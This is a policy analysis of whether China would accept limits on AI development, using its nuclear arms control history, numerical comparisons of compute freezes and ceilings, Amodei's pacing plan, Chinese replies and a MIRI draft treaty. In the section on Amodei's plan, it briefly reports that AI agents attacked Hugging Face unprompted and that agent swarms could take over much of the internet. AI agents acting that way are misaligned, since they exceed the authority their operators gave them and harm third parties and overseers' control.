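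China also takes credit in the paper for leading work on two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, which the five recognised nuclear powers compiled together. The glossary is a close precedent for the shared vocabulary on AI risk that Liu Chong proposes, though not an encouraging one for people who hope that a vocabulary leads to limits. The five powers have met since 2010 without producing anything tangible on arms control, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

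### Shenzhen

On 16 October 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that involving China in nuclear disarmament talks would be neither fair nor reasonable. Five weeks later Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. The three agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

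China called three-way arms control talks a trick in 2020, so joining this dialogue was a change. But the subject had also changed, from cutting arsenals to reducing risks, and the declaration has no timetable, ceilings or inspections. Portal Obronny notes that China made no separate commitment on the size of its arsenal, on testing or on AI in nuclear systems, and argues that such a dialogue gives China status and time to keep building its arsenal.

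Observers disagree about whether China has softened its main condition, that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks did not repeat it, but Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists on it. The omission is weak evidence of a change, because Xi was hosting and wanted a smooth meeting, and Mao had repeated the old position shortly before.

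Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. A cut of that size would leave about 1,700 warheads in the usable American stockpile, nearly three times China's total. If Beijing really named this figure, it is asking for much less than it did in 2020, when Fu asked for equality. No Chinese official has confirmed the figure, and Trump may have been giving an example.

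*From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations paper, suggests that China, Russia and the United States could begin by promising to announce missile launches in advance. China already has such an agreement with Russia and voluntarily notified Washington before two Pacific missile tests, in 2024 and 2026. A later step might be a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missile launchers and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach.

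### Why China joins or refuses

The simplest explanation is relative strength: China refuses agreements that would lock in its weakness and signs those that require little of it. This fits its positions on the 1963 test ban and the NPT, and its refusal of three-way limits with the United States and Russia. It fits the 1996 test ban less well, although that ban also stopped the United States from testing new designs and made it harder for India to catch up. Nor does it explain why China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia, which has nearly nine times as many warheads as China, but not with the United States. In that case, the quality of the relationship seems to matter more than warhead numbers.

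Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, emphasises status and reputation. In *Social States* (2008) he argues that signing the test ban reduced China's relative power somewhat, and that its leaders signed mainly because they did not want to be blamed for wrecking a popular treaty. By mid-1996 China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing, and Japan had frozen most of its grant aid to China in protest. In 1963 China had less of a reputation to protect, since it did not yet hold its seat at the United Nations. Billingslea's appeal to great-power status failed in 2020, perhaps because it came from a rival and China could point to a common view that the two largest arsenals should shrink first.

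A third explanation is that Chinese weapons scientists may have persuaded officials that arms limits could make China safer. From the 1980s these scientists met foreign colleagues, studied arms control and began to advise Chinese diplomats. Johnston considered this explanation in a 1996 article but leaned towards the view that officials had adopted new tactics without changing their basic beliefs about security.

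Evan Medeiros, who later worked on Asia policy in the Obama White House, puts more weight on outside pressure. His book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) traces how American sanctions and inducements led China to tighten its controls on nuclear and missile exports. In 1997, for example, China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Washington then allowed American companies to sell China civilian reactor technology. That is the nearest precedent for offering China AI chips in exchange for safety commitments, but it involved limits on what China sold to others, and American pressure has never persuaded China to limit its own arsenal.

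### What each explanation predicts for AI

The four explanations give different forecasts for the kinds of agreement that Washington and Beijing might discuss.

| Explanation | Reporting incidents | Not releasing dangerous models | A freeze on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength | Accepts, because it costs little | Accepts if open release no longer helps it compete | Refuses until nearly level |
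| Status and reputation | Accepts, if the two sides present it as equals | Accepts if most countries want the rule | Accepts only to avoid being the lone holdout |
| Learning by experts | Accepts once experts agree on definitions | Accepts as experts see the harm | Accepts if experts convince leaders that loss of control is likely |
| Outside pressure | Accepts with little pressure | Accepts in return for chips, or under threat of sanctions | Refuses |

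Incident reporting is the least useful measure for distinguishing the four explanations, since all of them predict that China would agree to it. A rule against releasing dangerous models would be a better test. Like the export controls that Medeiros studied, it would restrict what others can get from China but not what Chinese companies can build for themselves. If China accepted such a rule soon after an offer of better chips, that would support the pressure explanation, whereas accepting it only after most members of the United Nations had endorsed it would support Johnston's.

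China's conduct on AI so far gives the status explanation mixed support. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. Two months later it agreed to the Lima statement with the United States alone. China may have valued recognition from Washington more than the approval of a larger group, or it may have preferred a text its own officials had helped write.

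China's government has weaker institutions for learning from its experts on AI than it had on nuclear weapons. Chinese scientists who built the weapons served on the delegations and had the military's trust. Chinese AI experts meet Americans often, but He Lifeng's trade team now runs the official talks, and the public record does not show who advises it on the technology. The experts' influence would probably appear first in Party publications, and *Qiushi*'s warning in November about an intelligence explosion may be an early sign of it.

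Whether China could argue that it is much weaker than the United States, as it does with warheads, depends largely on what an agreement would limit. That argument would be hard to make about AI models, because China's best models are months behind American ones and Guo has called the two countries the "two leading AI powers". It would be easier to make about compute, where the American advantage is about seven to one on Epoch AI's figures, close to the ratio of eight to one in warheads. If Washington proposed to cap or freeze compute, Chinese diplomats could reuse the argument they have made since 2020, including the demand that the larger side cut first.

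The test ban shows that China can accept a freeze while far behind. It could do so in 1996 because a nuclear force does not have to match its rival's to be useful. A few dozen warheads that survive an attack may be enough to deter one, and China's existing designs could provide that deterrent. Nobody knows whether there is an equivalent level in AI. A country whose models are six months behind might still be able to defend its networks, or it might be exposed to every flaw that the better model finds first. The 1996 precedent suggests that Chinese leaders could sign a limit on AI once they reach a level they consider enough for security, even if it is short of the best. Nothing in China's nuclear record suggests that they would agree to stop in second place if they believe that only the leader is safe.

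## Equal limits on unequal programmes

A limit on AI development can cap the chips each country uses or the abilities its models may reach. Either kind can set the same terms for both countries and still change the gap between them, so an American critic and a Chinese critic can each think the same proposal is unfair to their own country.

### Four limits compared

In an example with invented figures, the leading country has 10 units of compute, the follower has 2, and the follower needs seven months to match the leader's current best model. A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings, so these figures are consistent if effective compute doubles every three months in both countries. If half of this growth comes from adding chips and half from better methods that both countries know, better methods alone would double effective compute every six months.

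Under a freeze in place, neither country may add chips, so the leader stays at 10 units and the follower at 2. The limit is the same for both, but it lengthens the lead because progress can come only from better methods. The follower then needs about 14 months to make up the same fivefold gap.

Under an equal limit of 4 units, the leader has to switch off 6 of its 10, while the follower may double its 2. The leader then cannot beat its own best model until better methods make up for the missing chips, which takes about eight months. If the follower has built its 2 extra units by then, it matches that model just as the leader becomes able to improve on it, and the two advance together. Without the limit, the follower would have matched that model a month sooner, but the leader would already have had a better one.

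A fixed ratio of 5:3 recalls the naval treaty of 1922. If the leader cuts to 5 units and the follower grows to 3, their combined compute is the same as under the equal ceiling. The leader returns to its present level after six months and the follower reaches that level after about ten and a half, so the lead shrinks to four and a half months. The 1922 ratio was close to the navies' existing strengths, and Japanese officers came to resent it. The same ratio would be generous to the follower here, because its compute would rise from a fifth of the leader's to three-fifths.

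A shared ceiling on capability bars both countries from building anything better than the leader's current best model. The leader has to stop at once, while the follower is unaffected for seven months, until it catches up, and then loses the chance to overtake. Their models end up equally good, but the leader still has at least five times as many chips, so it can run far more copies of its model and would probably be the first to train a better one if the agreement collapsed.

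| Limit | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up | The lead | In what sense equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | New chips | New chips | Grows from 7 months to about 14 | Reciprocity |
| Equal ceiling of 4 units | 6 of its 10 units | Growth beyond 4 units | Gone after about 8 months | Reciprocity; parity in compute, then in models |
| Ratio of 5:3 | 5 of its 10 units | Growth beyond 3 units | Shrinks to about 4½ months | Same kind of duty, different amounts |
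| Capability ceiling | All further progress in models | Nothing at first, then the chance to overtake | Gone after 7 months | Reciprocity; parity in models but not in compute |

The table omits sovereign equality and equal standing because neither depends on the numbers. Two governments could draft any of these limits together and sign freely, or one could draft it and press the other to accept it.

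Whether equal limits make both sides equally secure depends on how the leader uses its lead. If the leader's models can break into the follower's networks, a freeze makes the follower wait twice as long for equally good defences. If the leader relies on its models to offset some other weakness, an equal ceiling leaves it more exposed than before.

A freeze on chips would keep the lead at seven months if it held the leader at 10 units and let the follower grow to about 4.5. The follower's exact limit depends on how much progress comes from methods. But whenever progress slows, a gap of a given size takes longer to close, so a rule that keeps the lead the same has to let the follower catch up somewhat in chips.

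In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler expects either a continuing race with a few rules or the same ceiling on capabilities for both countries. alesziegler thinks China is far less likely to accept lower capabilities than America's, because its leaders remember that the country was behind in almost everything in 1990 and now see it leading in many fields. This is a good reason to doubt that Beijing would sign a freeze that kept it behind. But China signed the nuclear test ban while far behind, and the post does not explain why Washington would accept an equal ceiling.

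Another forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, suggests lengthening the time between new generations of frontier models. Outsiders could easily see the dates, and everyone could speed up again if a rival defected. The post argues that a Chinese laboratory might agree more readily to a rule that keeps its chance of catching up. In the example, a compulsory wait before each advance of the frontier would at first delay only the leader, because the follower is behind it.

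The post compares this with SALT, arguing that a freeze that kept a small American advantage suited the Soviet Union better than an unlimited race. The comparison is only partly right, because the Soviet Union had more missile silos than the United States when the 1972 agreement froze their number.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The best-known proposal to slow down comes from Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense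 in 2023, when nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, but that researchers would learn a great deal from current models.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He says the steps need not come strictly in this order.

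He suggests four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, for which he offers SALT as a model.

Amodei's plan is meant to protect the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore seems not to want to reach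 the top level of his own ladder soon.

Amodei treats a lead as time that the leader can use for safety. He told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that to make its own systems safe, and that export controls could create the lead. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his November essay says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead if its American rivals did the same.

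He also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. An American law would bind only American companies, and each wait could delay them by up to three months, though the delay would be shorter if their staff and older models kept working.

Export controls would offset that loss, and they are the part of the plan that Beijing has most reason to dislike. Washington would slow the follower without its consent so that the leader could choose to slow down. A speed limit that both countries signed would be reciprocal, but if the chip controls remained, it would work much like the freeze in place, or worse for the follower, since only the leader could freely buy more chips. China's equal standing is also doubtful, because companies in democratic countries could have settled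 the standards before it joined.

The New Indian Express applies the Leuven model of an AI race to the plan. In one of the model's outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The newspaper argues that making the follower more afraid of a catastrophe is the way out of Subversion, and that taking away its chips does not help. This is a serious objection, because in the model a wider gap also makes the follower more tempted to race. The newspaper adds that the September essay spends one sentence on sharing information about incidents with China and three paragraphs on chips. The sequel welcomes the new incident channel in a footnote.

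Defenders of the controls expect the opposite. Anthropic wrote in May that the United States was most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defended its advantage in compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also recommends extending the lead to gain time and leverage. China may then accept more, but the terms would probably be closer to the freeze than to the equal ceiling.

The SALT comparison also has a practical weakness, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot easily show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. The essay concedes that companies might get round limits on inputs such as chips.

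In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has described it as a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose, while accepting that the case for export controls may be sound. Washington could follow this advice without changing any of its policies, but politer language would still leave China behind.

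### What the Chinese replies object to

The foreign ministry replied within days. On 14 September Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He rejected the way the Americans were talking about AI but did not say whether companies should slow down.

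The *Global Times* was more hostile. In a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, it described the proposal as an attempt to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude it from global governance. English-language coverage of the Chinese reaction also used the phrase "Cold War playbook", but it is unclear which official or newspaper first said it.

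Qi, writing for the same newspaper, interviewed three Chinese commentators:

- Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a country wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. He predicted that no company would really do so, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".
- Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a story that protects investors. He thought it gave American companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming edge.
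- Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute for international trade, blamed American zero-sum thinking. He said it was splitting the supply chain, and that the major economies needed to coordinate because no country could handle AI's challenges alone.

Most of these objections are to slowing down unequally. The *Global Times* complains about barriers and exclusion, but a limit that China helped write would involve neither. Ma doubts that the Americans are sincere, which inspectors could settle. Zhou's remarks would support a joint limit. Only Li disputes the reason for slowing down, because he treats the danger as a pretext. If he is right, even an equal limit would be pointless. But he argues that the warning benefits investors, which doesn't make it false.

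Ma's prediction has so far proved wrong about Anthropic, which delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models. It has so far held for Google, which, according to Freedom Bunker, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Chinese readers had grounds for suspicion before September. Researchers at a Fudan University centre had described Amodei's June essay as a plan for a "trusted coalition" of the United States and its allies that would coordinate on AI risk and tighten chip controls. The centre also noted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause came with "strict limitations". Readers of these summaries would probably have seen the September plan as a continuation of the same policy.

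Only a few Chinese commentators openly favour slowing down. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Liu Chong accepts that a company may have to slow or stop its training as the risk grows. Neither asks China to accept a lower limit than America's. Scholars may find it awkward to go further while the foreign ministry calls the American warnings fear-mongering.

### The American fear of stopping alone

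American opponents of a slowdown make Ma's argument in reverse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said the companies should answer for what they build but that staying ahead of China was important, Qi reports. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

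Trump rejected limits outright. He said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express points out that in the Leuven model, such beliefs about the prize shrink the room for agreement more than any other factor. A Chinese official who took these statements seriously would have to conclude that second place was worth nothing, and so would be less likely to accept a limit that kept China there.

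Amodei shares part of this fear. He told CBS News that his plan's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not also slow down.

Johnson and Ma each expect the other's country to keep racing, and neither can be sure whether it has stopped without a way to check. The two sides would also object to different limits. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead that Johnson wants to keep, and the *Global Times* would see it as proof of what it had said about American motives. An equal ceiling would meet the Chinese objection by giving up that lead.

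It is also uncertain how soon China would overtake the United States if only the United States slowed down. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In Gan's model, overtaking a leader that has stopped takes 12 months. *America First*, a newsletter essay, claims that only one country can now produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself.

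AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the government could do this with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. The American objection is therefore strong against a long unilateral pause but weak against a delay of a few weeks. Nobody yet knows how many such delays the US could make without losing its lead.

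### A treaty with two leaders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is based on the assumption that the United States and China must lead together. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and could later admit others. Each would also have support for its own independent checks on the other. No other proposal gives China such a clear form of equal standing. Other countries would get much less, since membership is meant to be worldwide but only a few could change the rules. Cai Cuihong would probably call it a closed club, even though China would be a founder.

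The draft treaty's main limit is the same for all and is based on the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) a company uses to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have banned both. Both countries would have to train with less computation than they already use.

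Because methods keep improving, the draft also restricts research that moves towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to check. It bars anyone from keeping more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to small companies and university laboratories. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, which goes well beyond what Cai and Liu have said China should accept.

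Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead". That is true of the race to build better models, but less obviously true of existing models, which people could keep using under the treaty. On the day of signing, the best of these would be American and closed, and the research restrictions would make them hard to match. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably say that the treaty's equal ceilings had frozen the existing gap, and might ask for access to the American models or for permission to build up to their level first. Granting the second request would turn the treaty into the capability ceiling of the example.

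China could also gain a say in export controls on AI chips, which it has never had in its trade disputes with Washington. The draft includes controls on these chips and the equipment to make them, to stop the technology from spreading. As a leader of the coalition, China would help run the controls and would no longer be their main target, a position similar to the one it holds under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

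The obstacle is how strongly governments would have to believe in the danger to accept the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, but concede that governments lack the political will for one. They warn that a treaty between only the United States and China would fail within a couple of years as the next competitor caught up. The United States would have to give up its lead and then join China in forcing other countries to stop.

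### Who decides when a limit ends

A limit that is equal while in force can still leave the two sides unequal when it ends. When a freeze ends, the leader still has its 10 units and the follower its 2. When a capability ceiling ends, both have equally good models, but the leader has more chips and can soon pull ahead again. When an equal compute ceiling ends, both restart with the same compute, unless one can build data centres faster.

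Finke examines how governments might settle this in advance, assuming a cap on training compute that signatories raise in stages. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the NPT, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave.

Finke lists four qualities that a condition for raising the limit should have. It should accurately track whether the danger has fallen, everyone should be able to see whether it has been met, it should leave governments enough freedom to decide for themselves, and it should have a successful precedent. He ranks accuracy first and freedom second. He adds that a larger gap allows a condition to be more accurate but harder to check, assuming that the leading country cares most about reducing risk.

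Ending a limit when "experts agree that the new safety methods work" may be the right test, but it favours the country with the best models, which will know most about whether the methods work. The other country would have to rely on the leader's evidence. A fixed end date is much easier to check, but companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the whole term preparing to race, and the country with more money and factories can prepare better.

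Finke recommends a limit that holds for a fixed period and a new organisation, founded at the start, to work out the conditions for relaxing it afterwards. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, and he was thinking of a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires the chips to catch up. The notice would help the weaker signatory less if the stronger one left, because the weaker one could not multiply its compute by five in four months.

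Voting rules in the new organisation would matter as much as the length of the term. Finke assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO, the American-led alliance of more than 30 countries. If each had one vote, China would lose any dispute in which the allies voted together, so it would presumably ask for a veto, just as the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto in 1946. But if the United States had a veto too, it could refuse to relax a freeze that preserved its lead, and China's only remedy would be to give notice and leave.
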